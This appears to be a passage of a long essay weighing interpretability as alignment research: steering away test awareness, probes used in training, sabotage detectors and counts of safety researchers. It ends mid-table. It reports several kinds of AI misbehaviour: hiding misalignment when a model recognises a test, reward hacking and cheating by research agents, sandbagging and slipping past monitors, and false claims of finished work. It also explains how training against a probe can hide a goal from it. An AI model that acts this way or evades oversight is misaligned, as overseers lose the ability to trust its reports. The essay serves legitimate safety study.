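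All these comparisons favour the probe when researchers know what they want to detect and have examples of it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no examples to train a probe on. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a sparse autoencoder detected a difference that a behavioural test missed. They compared GPT-4o with a version that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Both scored 0 per cent on the main measure of misalignment, but an autoencoder feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the cheating version. However, the researchers knew in advance which version had learned to cheat.

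### Repairing the tests

In the same reply to Segerie in 2023, Hubinger argued that people would probably need interpretability to build good safety evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided an example two years later. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was 0 per cent, but rose to about 8 per cent when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested.

Steering let Anthropic keep its existing tests. Writing more realistic ones takes a lot of work. Nanda's team notes that the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce test material. The steering method was also very simple, and in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case to argue that simple steering can do better than complex methods. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into, did no better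 here.

The 8 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Nanda's team points out that the direction researchers subtracted might have contained some concepts related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests. In that case the steering could have caused bad behaviour that the model might never have shown on its own. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers should check for it. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show whether steering in general makes the model behave badly, but not whether this particular direction contained concepts related to misalignment.

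However, the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. If the model still recognised a quarter of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent would mean about 11 per cent in the tests it didn't recognise. The model may also have been responding to signs that a scenario was fictional rather than to signs that it was a test, and a model might treat a harmful request in a novel differently from one in a test.

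Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with the Jacobian lens. In some alignment tests, the model's activations disposed it to say words including "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. This supports the Sonnet 4.5 result because the researchers found the representations by a different method. But this work also comes from Anthropic, and the removal may again have affected more than test awareness.

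### Correcting the training

If researchers can find an unwanted goal in a model's activations, they might use that knowledge to train the goal away. The most direct way would be to penalise the model whenever a probe detects the goal. Training normally adjusts the model to make some measure of error, called the loss, as small as possible. The training team could add the probe's score to the loss:

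total loss = task loss + λ(w · h)

Here h is the model's activations, w is the direction that the probe reads, and λ sets how much the probe counts.

Training can lower this score by making the adviser stop planning to mislead people. It can also move the same plan to another direction, at right angles to w, where the probe reads zero but later layers can still use the plan. Both changes reduce the loss, and nothing in the formula favours honesty. After training, the company can no longer tell from a low score which change occurred. Segerie quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on this problem: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

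Suppose the company trains 100 versions of the adviser, and 20 of them have the hidden goal. Its probe catches 18 of those and raises no false alarms. If the company throws away the 18, then 2 of the remaining 82 versions have the goal, or about 2 per cent. If it penalises the 18 instead, this might remove the goal from half of them and hide it in the other half. The company would then keep all 100 versions, and all would pass the probe, but 11 would have the goal, made up of the 9 in which it was hidden and the 2 that the probe missed at first. Throwing models away also selects for goals that the probe can't detect, but much less strongly than training each model against the probe does.

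Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought Segerie was applying this objection too narrowly, because any technique that trains a model to satisfy a check, including training on human ratings, puts some pressure on the model to fool that check. He is right that the problem isn't specific to interpretability, but it still means that a company should keep at least one good detector out of training.

The same precaution matters for the medical scan that Amodei hopes for, because he wants developers to scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. The second scan is informative if they treated the model with better training data, but a normal result means very little if they trained the model until the scan looked normal.

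Concept ablation fine-tuning, an example that Nanda's team gives, blocks a concept while the model is learning. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, the training team replaces the activations h with

h − (h · d)d,

which removes the part of h that lies along d. The model might still learn to represent the concept somewhere else, and how likely that is depends on whether the concept helps it score well. The financial adviser could have earned the same ratings by aiming at accuracy, because the raters approved only of accurate answers. Blocking the concept of the reader's approval would therefore cost it nothing as long as it learned to be accurate. If the raters had rewarded pleasing mistakes, training would keep pushing the model to rebuild the concept, and the company would do better to fix the ratings.

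A more ambitious proposal is to find the part of a model that represents its goal and put a better goal there. Segerie considered this promising because researchers wouldn't have to understand the rest of the model. He pointed to work in which researchers influenced where a maze-solving network went. But that network's goal may just be a place in the maze. Nobody knows whether a language model has a single, compact goal that could be replaced. Segerie also doubted that anyone could use steering reliably against deception.

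### Discoveries that nobody planned

Segerie wanted researchers to explain in advance how their work would reduce risk. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that people couldn't have described the applications of electricity before they knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought that was reason enough to recommend it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it.

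Segerie answered that this argument could justify nearly any research, since almost any of it might lead to an unforeseen breakthrough, so people still have to compare the likely benefits and difficulties of each direction. That seems right about choosing between projects. Ngo's argument is better as a warning against rejecting a whole field because nobody can describe its final uses. Ngo returned to the theme in 2025, after Nanda's team recommended choosing projects by how they would help advanced AI go well. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. Shah replied that the great majority of progress comes from more modest steps, and that many people sincerely expect such steps to reduce the risk substantially.

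Shah's case for interpretability lies between the two. He sees it mainly as a way to create affordances, new things people can do with a model that could help them build or improve alignment methods. If an AI could check what another AI was thinking about, two systems debating before a judge could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. If researchers could find the consideration that decided a model's answer, testers could design situations that change it. After an AI caused a serious incident, investigators could look for the cause, such as deception, a badly specified goal or ignorance. Nanda's team did this on a small scale when it studied Gemini's resistance to being shut down, though in that case the model's written reasoning was enough to find the cause.

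Shah wanted researchers to try their methods on practical tasks, because someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at the task. He didn't expect to be able to predict which affordances would emerge from years of further work.

The Jacobian lens has since led to a new training method. People can put into words and deliberately reason with only a small part of their brain's activity, the part to which they have conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues were studying something like this in language models, and found a comparable set of representations that the lens can identify. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiments, when the researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

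If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses to talk, then training what it would say might change what it thinks when it says nothing. The researchers tested this by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training the ethical behaviour itself. The model still behaved measurably better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement, so they seem to have caused it.

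This is a good example of what Ngo was describing, because the training method came from a question about how models think. The method is recent, and its inventors work at the company that trained the model. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside author set out to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model, but not the training method. The method also has a drawback for auditors, because once a company has trained a model in a way that puts "honest" among its unspoken words, seeing that word is much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

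Segerie was also cautious about basic research because it can make AI more capable as well as safer. He mentioned a method very similar to the logit lens, an older tool that the Jacobian lens refines. That method was used in practice to make models run faster, not to detect deception.

### How much understanding is enough

Amodei's April 2025 essay argues that interpretability research needs to speed up. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also supported restricting chip exports to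 China, partly because the restrictions might result in a lead of a year or two, which would give interpretability more time to mature.

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that the field's returns so far were roughly nonexistent. They listed methods that had looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

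Hendrycks and Hiscott thought these failures had a common cause. Large AI models are complex systems like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. A model's parameters can take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation covered everything, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large. An explanation that covers only the main patterns leaves out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

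The last point is a real problem for audits, because a hidden goal may affect a model's behaviour only in rare situations. But the argument about size applies to explaining a whole model. An auditor asks a much narrower question, and the answer may be as short as "it flatters people who can't check". An auditor can find a bad goal without explaining the rest of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the rest of the body. But an auditor can't declare a model free of every bad goal.

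Amodei and his critics disagree less about the value of partial understanding. Amodei wrote that the race between interpretability and AI isn't all or nothing, since each advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to study models' internals, but to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They say it has made models more honest and harder to jailbreak, though Hendrycks has worked on the approach and so isn't a neutral judge of it.

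The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came later in 2025, is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability has returned almost nothing, because work with a model's internals solved a practical problem for a leading company. But Anthropic solved it by subtracting one direction spread across many neurons, without tracing the circuits behind it. This method is much closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to reverse-engineering.

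### Which uses have evidence on frontier models

Of the ways that understanding a model could help to align it, repairing alignment tests has the best evidence on frontier models. Anthropic used this approach on a commercial model before release, and it changed the answer to a question the company needed to settle. Other researchers would still need to repeat the work at other companies and check what the steering removes.

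The evidence for audits is more mixed. Researchers have found useful leads by studying the internals of models as large as GPT-4o, but they had planted the problem themselves or already knew which model had it. The harder test would be to find an unsuspected goal in a commercial model and then confirm it through the model's behaviour.

Basic research into how models work internally has now led to one training method, which its inventors report works. Using a model's internals to correct its training directly is still mostly unproven. Researchers have tested concept ablation on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody yet knows how far a more capable model could learn to work around it.

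## Interpretability as a tool for safer alignment research later

Someone who doubts that interpretability is alignment research, or that it will ever correct a model's goals, could still want people to work on it now. Alignment researchers will try many new methods in the coming years, and some will fail in ways that look like success. A good view of a model's internals might expose these failures before anyone relies on the model. If AI systems took over much of the research, people would also need such a view to find out whether those systems were doing it honestly.

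### Checking a new method

Suppose the training team invents a new way to train the financial adviser, and the adviser then answers every test question honestly, including the ones that look impossible to check. The method may have given it the right goal or made it better at spotting test questions, and the test scores would be the same either way. An audit of the adviser's internals could distinguish the two cases if the old goal left a trace there and the team had not used the audit's tools in training.

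Hubinger described this use in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his interpretation of conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In Hubinger's account, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second attempt. They could examine a model before release and, if it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and train another. This works as long as the AI isn't actively trying to make the tools give misleading results. The approach therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous cases, but it still covers many others. For instance, nothing in the adviser's original training taught it to hide from a probe.

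A check on a training method can also be useful even if it is slow and expensive, because researchers need the answer only once. They might spend months on one model to learn whether the method works, whereas a monitor on a released product has to run on every conversation.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a real case where such a check would help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, has become harder to monitor. The Stack reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model card describes this change as "a substantial decrease". Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol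 did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

Half as many flags could mean that the model misbehaves half as often, or that it misbehaves as often as before and the monitor catches half as large a share. The improvement may well be real, since OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favour Astra and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), a commentary on LessWrong, treats some of the better behaviour as a possible warning sign. More transcripts of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right. OpenAI concluded that the results show the importance of alignment audits that go beyond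 the chain of thought. Such audits needn't use a model's internals, but internals are an obvious place to look when the text becomes less informative.

Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. If that happened, activations would be the only record of the reasoning, although researchers might have to adapt their current tools to the new designs.

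### Checking an AI that does the research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate a piece of work. A reader of a string theory textbook, for example, can check the book itself or consider who wrote it and how. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do good work, so they don't rely on the output alone. They have much less evidence of this kind about AI systems, but interpretability could supply some.

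How much this matters depends on the kind of research. If an AI system proposes a training method and people can measure whether it works, they may not need to know much about the system's motives. Carlsmith contrasts research like this with conceptual research, such as developing threat models or overall safety strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. An expert could read a subtly sabotaged conceptual argument several times and still approve it.

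Some invented numbers can illustrate what a detector would add. Suppose a company uses an AI system for alignment research and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is sabotaging its work. The company has a detector that reads the system's activations and flags 80 per cent of sabotaging systems, but also 5 per cent of honest ones.

Out of 1,000 systems like this, 100 are saboteurs, and the detector flags 80 of them and passes 20. Of the 900 honest systems, it flags 45 and passes 855. It therefore passes 875 systems, of which 20, or about 2.3 per cent, are saboteurs. It flags 125, of which 80, or 64 per cent, are saboteurs. In general, if p is the chance of sabotage before the test, s the share of saboteurs that the detector flags and f the share of honest systems that it flags, the chance of sabotage after a pass is

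p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A fall from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent is useful, but whether it is enough depends on what the company does next. It might accept the remaining risk for a study of chatbot flattery and reject it for the safety case of a much more powerful system. Since more than a third of the flagged systems are honest, a flag is a reason to investigate a system but doesn't prove that it is dishonest.

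### If the model can evade the detector

Now suppose the AI system has learned to keep its plans out of the activations that the detector reads, so that the detector flags only 20 per cent of saboteurs. It then passes 80 of the 100 saboteurs along with the 855 honest systems. A system that passes still has about an 8.6 per cent chance of being a saboteur, so the company has learned almost nothing from the test. If the company still believes that the detector catches 80 per cent of saboteurs, it will act as though the chance were 2.3 per cent.

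The company would therefore have to keep measuring the detector's sensitivity. It could train some systems to sabotage research and count how many the detector flags, much as Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. The measured sensitivity could be too high, because systems trained to sabotage research may be easier to catch than systems that do so without anyone intending it.

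Running the detector again doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it flags half of all potential saboteurs no more often than it flags honest systems, and catches the other half 80 per cent of the time. One clean result lowers the chance of sabotage from 10 to about 6.3 per cent. More clean results can rule out only the saboteurs the detector is able to catch, so the chance never falls below about 5.3 per cent. A company that treated ten clean results as independent evidence would put the chance at practically zero.

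Nobody knows how well future models will evade these detectors. OpenAI's results concern monitors that read text, and models may find it harder to control their activations than their words. Carlsmith thinks AI systems that can manipulate their internal states might also corrupt the evidence from interpretability. A model could also become hard to read without trying to hide anything. In Hubinger's account, Olah expected the concepts inside models to become clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as they surpassed it. Hubinger thought people might still be able to understand those concepts with help from AI.

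### What automated researchers have done so far

AI systems already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem at once and shared their results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

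The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the new training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had hidden from the agents, and most of the improvement carried over to behavioural audits and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

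For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the automated method, because people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck.

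In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on the audit's alignment measure, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten problems, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would persist through long further training on other tasks.

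The study also contains a small example of the problem a sabotage detector is meant to address. The researchers checked 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

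But the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught 80 per cent of cases, the true rate was about 3 per cent, and if it caught 20 per cent, the true rate was about 12 per cent. The monitor read the agents' actions and their written reasoning, and some agents had described their tricks quite openly in that reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. If a model could keep such thoughts out of its text, as Astra sometimes can, this monitor would be much less useful and a check on activations would be more valuable.

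### Honest mistakes

A perfect sabotage detector would still miss an important kind of failure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. They point out that nobody can safely measure alignment by releasing a powerful system and waiting to see whether it does something terrible. Researchers have to use indirect measures, including probes, and judge how much those measures reveal about alignment. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, so training an AI on human approval encourages the errors that people don't notice.

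Suppose that even an honest system's safety assessment has a 15 per cent chance of containing a serious error, and that sabotage always produces one. Without a detector, the chance of a serious error is 23.5 per cent. If the system passes the detector with 80 per cent sensitivity, that chance falls to about 17 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from the lower risk of sabotage, and most of the remaining risk is honest error.

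Interpretability might also help catch some of the false claims that models make about their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples. If a model represents such a claim as false, a probe could flag it even without evidence of a larger plan to deceive. But a probe for dishonesty can't find a mistake that the model believes, and papers that rely on the same probe would share its errors.

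### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short LessWrong post, accepts part of the case for using interpretability in later research, but is mainly a warning about motives. At its peak, the space race used 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. This surprised the author until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one in a Soviet city. The author suspects that interpretability has grown for a similar reason. Researchers see it as work to save the world, while AI companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products.

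In a footnote, the author grants that interpretability could plausibly help with weakly aligned, somewhat superhuman systems that do alignment research for people. But the author objects that the effort going into this is "highly disproportionate to how promising it is", and that nobody has backed it with plans to use such systems for the quite different kind of alignment research the author thinks necessary.

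The complaint about plans is still mostly right. OpenAI has stated the need for audits that go beyond written reasoning, but that falls short of a plan, which would specify which decisions depend on the results and what happens when a test flags a system. For example, a company could commit to not using an AI system's safety research until the system has passed a test of its internals. If the test had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the company would sometimes have to stop an honest and very productive system, and its managers would be tempted to explain the flag away. Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment research has authors at Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team. Yet the safeguards it describes rely on code, written reasoning and test results, so it is not yet a model for how to use internal checks.

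It's also uncertain whether interpretability tools will be ready in time, which already worried Amodei in 2025. AI can now automate research on well-measured problems, but no detector yet has a known rate of catching sabotage. That is tolerable while people can check the results with benchmarks. The tools need to be ready before people start to rely on AI research that they can't check without them.

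### Gains to capabilities

The post cites Hyena, a proposed rival to the transformer whose creators drew on interpretability research, as evidence that interpretability speeds up AI development. Commenters were sceptical. One replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway, and that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. The commenter thought interpretability was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, unlike most research on aligning very advanced AI.

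Another commenter thought that Olah's work had shaped how many people understand deep learning, and had probably improved their work on capabilities in ways that nobody could trace. A good linear algebra textbook has a similar influence. The first commenter answered that companies tend to underinvest in such diffuse benefits, so these benefits can't explain why companies would pay for interpretability. This is a good reply to the claim about companies' motives, but it doesn't show that the effect on capabilities is small.

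Olah had already accepted some of this risk by 2019. According to Hubinger, Olah thought the main question was whether engineers who understand their models can design better ones than automated trial and error. If so, interpretability would speed up AI but also move the field towards building systems that people understand. If not, both effects would be small, and auditing would still be useful. Olah expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

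The objection applies more to general understanding than to a narrow detector, because learning that its AI system is a saboteur does little to help a company improve a product. But a working detector would make the company more confident in automated research of every kind, including capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of evaluating AI work slows both alignment and capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to overcome it. A reliable detector could therefore make alignment research safer but leave less time for it. The net effect depends on how much of the extra automated work the company devotes to safety.

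### Build it now or leave it to AI systems

If AI systems will soon do interpretability research themselves, a tool that people build today may not be useful for long. Suppose automated researchers become available in two years and work 20 times as fast as people. A person who spends this year improving a detector would then save about two and a half weeks of automated work. That work would probably also be cheaper, since Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Carlsmith isn't sure how much large amounts of automated interpretability research would help make AI systems trustworthy, but his guess is "quite a lot".

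Two and a half weeks could still matter if the company needs the detector before it hands over any important work. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues outline, people have to establish that the first AIs that do research aren't scheming, and each generation then helps assess the next. A scheming AI that helps build the first detector could make it miss its own scheming. So people need at least one check that they developed and tested without relying on the AI being checked, even if the check is crude and AI systems later improve it.

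Work on tests is more likely to be useful later than work on any particular tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents need a benchmark to measure their progress. For interpretability, the equivalent would be a collection of models like *AuditBench*, including some with planted sabotage. It would need to be varied, because Chen and colleagues found that agents working against only one benchmark didn't produce methods that generalised. Companies also need to record activations, give auditors access to them and agree on which detectors to keep out of training, and faster research won't do much to speed up those decisions.

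People who would otherwise refine existing methods against well-defined benchmarks have the strongest reason to work on something else. When Chen and colleagues started 30 automated runs from human ideas, the runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Earlier human research can still be useful to agents. In one comparison, agents that did a literature review closed 29.4 per cent of the distance to a perfect score, while agents that skipped it closed 20.7 per cent, although each figure comes from a single run. To defend against jailbreaks, agents edited the direction in a model's activations that governs refusals. Human interpretability researchers had described that direction in 2024. A new finding about how models work could help automated researchers in the same way.

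People could also move to questions that AI systems may answer less reliably, such as how to combine many related pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. But this assumes that automation comes soon and extends to interpretability. Chen and colleagues studied problems with clear scores, but there is no such score yet for finding an unknown goal. If AI systems remain poor at it for another decade, tools built now will keep most of their value. Models with planted goals would be useful in either case, because people who build detectors by hand also need something to test them on.

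## How surveys classify interpretability, and what that does to the headcount

Several researchers have published lists of the kinds of safety research, some with estimates of how many people work on each. Counting interpretability as alignment can by itself raise the apparent number of alignment researchers by more than half.

### Where the surveys put interpretability

The 2023 survey *AI Alignment* includes interpretability in alignment, but a 2025 taxonomy by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley separates the two. The taxonomy's first group covers teaching models the right objectives, supervising work that people can't easily check, and failures such as deceptive alignment. Mechanistic interpretability is in the fourth group, along with probing, model editing and attempts to extract what a model really believes. This puts the financial adviser's hidden goal in the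 first group and the internals team's search for it in the fourth. Control has no group of its own, and monitoring and containment are in the sixth, with benchmarks.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third edition of a yearly guide and links to about 800 papers and posts. *Methodology* explains that this edition replaced the guide's main division, between "control" and "understanding", with one between "black-box" work, on a model's behaviour, and "white-box" work, on its internals. A probe that monitors a running model could have gone under either of the old headings, but it now counts as white-box work regardless of its purpose.

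The second half, whose full title is *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, contains 14 research agendas. The team admits that this section "isn't very conceptually clean". The black-box half includes both training models to behave well and controlling models that might misbehave, so neither half corresponds to alignment.

Some closely related projects fall into different categories. Changing a model's internal representations while it runs appears as "steering" in the black-box half and as "activation engineering" in the white-box half. Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute's "White Box Control" project under lie detection and concept monitoring, not control. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) lists the alignment audit by Marks and colleagues under *Pragmatic interpretability*.

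All of this is acceptable in a guide meant to help people find papers. The team chose a tree in which the same person or paper can appear on several branches, and it says so. The overlap becomes a problem when someone treats the branches as separate groups of people.

AI companies mostly put interpretability and alignment in separate teams, going by Arb Research's list of safety teams in late 2025. At Anthropic, Olah led interpretability and Perez led control, while four other teams had "alignment" in their names. OpenAI had an alignment team, but its interpretability team belonged to a separate group called Safety Systems. Google DeepMind had an interpretability team and a "Loss of Control" team that handled both control and alignment testing. A team's place in a company may reflect who manages whom more than what the work is for, so this is weak evidence about what the words mean.

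Conference organisers use "alignment" much more broadly. In December 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI brought together more than 300 researchers for its Alignment Workshop. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, the talks covered control protocols, interpretability, cybersecurity and governance. Counting every attendee as an alignment researcher would give a larger number than most estimates of the whole subfield.

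### Counting people by organisation

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research. He estimated the size of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two people who each spend half their time on safety as one. The total was 604, about twice his estimate for 2022. He estimated that roughly another 500 were in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

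McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Adding up the active organisations in his table gives these totals:

| Category | FTEs | Share of total | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind and Apart Research, 30 each |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% | OpenAI, 15 |
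| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% | David Krueger's group, 15 |
| AI security | 21 | 3% | Realm Labs and Palisade, 6 each |
| Control | 11 | 2% | Redwood Research, 10 |
| Ten smaller categories | 49 | 8% | Vincent Conitzer's group, 8 |

The survey has no general category for alignment, so anyone who wants an alignment total has to decide which of the other categories to count. Nearly a third of the people are in a miscellaneous category that mixes research on supervising AI systems with research on jailbreaks.

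Assigning each organisation to a single category also distorts the subfield counts. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers are counted under interpretability, including any who work on control or on training methods. All 30 at Google DeepMind are counted under miscellaneous, including Nanda's interpretability team. The UK AI Security Institute's work on white-box control is counted under evaluations. The control count of 11 therefore covers only Redwood and one other small organisation, and leaves out the control researchers at the large companies.

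The sizes are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, he worked from their research agendas and output. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which McAleese listed at 10, put the true figure at about 18. The researcher also objected that the total counts people at organisations known for AI safety and misses those who do similar work elsewhere. McAleese agreed. His table would leave out someone who spends half the week testing language models and the other half on new alignment methods.

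Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years had all gone upwards. In 2022 he put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50, and now he puts it above 100. If the current figure is too low for the same reason, the commenter calculated, the field is 50 to 100 per cent larger than it looks. But part of the revision comes from a change in method. McAleese's older method assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, whereas the new one gives it today's size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early years and makes the field's growth, which he estimated at 21 per cent a year, look slower than it was.

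Interpretability probably has more people outside the known safety organisations than control does, because academics studied the insides of networks long before anyone called it safety research. Missing those people would distort the ratio between the two subfields as well as the total. Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred people in mechanistic interpretability alone is well above McAleese's 122.

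### Counting people by research agenda

Arb Research estimated the number of people working on most of its agendas instead of assigning each organisation to one. This avoids the problem with Anthropic, but the estimates for the 14 white-box agendas add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, and the upper figure is more than McAleese's total for the whole technical field.

Much of that is the same people counted more than once. Nanda is listed under five of the 14 agendas. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have identical lists of ten names and identical estimates of 30 to 60 FTEs. The names are only examples, so the two estimates may not cover the same people, but it isn't safe to add them together. The lists also include Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is likely to be a full-time interpretability researcher.

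The section also includes 30 to 60 FTEs for data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to examples in its training data, and four for research on links between human and machine learning. Both are useful to someone studying models, but the internals team does neither.

The headcount estimate for control is 5 to 50. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a separate agenda, with an estimate of 10 to 100, even though a company running a control programme would almost certainly do this monitoring too.

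The team spent about two hours on each entry and says it isn't expert in most of them. *Methodology* explains how the team collected and sorted papers, using software and language models for some of the filtering, but not how anyone arrived at the headcounts. A reader from the company AE Studio found that the original entry on its work had three papers with invented titles and a made-up critique with a placeholder link. The entry now has real titles. This is a reason to treat any single entry with caution, although 50 outside researchers had been asked to check the draft.

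The number of papers on an agenda is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods have 44 papers for an estimated 50 to 100 FTEs, while pragmatic interpretability has 3 papers for an estimated 30 to 60. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 202 papers across its agendas, with some repeats, compared with 22 in the review's section on control, but headcount may not differ by the same ratio.

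The largest group in Arb Research's review, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", works on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by training on their output. Most of these people work on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. By Christiano's definition, at least some of them do alignment research, since they change what a model tries to do. Most counts of safety researchers leave them out, presumably because their employers would pay for the work anyway.

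### From 4.5 to 1 to 8 to 1

A July 2026 LessWrong post used McAleese's count, with adjustments, to compare alignment with control. Out of about 750 people at established organisations, it put roughly 180 in work that "broadly looks like alignment" and 40 in control, with interpretability in neither group. That is a ratio of 4.5 to 1, and the author wanted about 8 to 1.

Now suppose that 140 people work on interpretability and someone reclassifies them as alignment researchers. Alignment then has 320 people and control has 40, so the field meets the target ratio of 8 to 1 even though nobody has changed jobs.

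The figure of 140 is invented to produce the required total, but the sourced figures are close to it. McAleese's table gives 122. It covers fewer people than the later estimate of 750, and if interpretability's share is still 20 per cent, about 151 of those 750 work on it. But the 180 may already include some of Anthropic's researchers, in which case adding all 122 counts those people twice. Leaving Anthropic out gives 82, which is too low because it also leaves out Olah's team.

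| Interpretability researchers added to alignment | Alignment | Control | Ratio |
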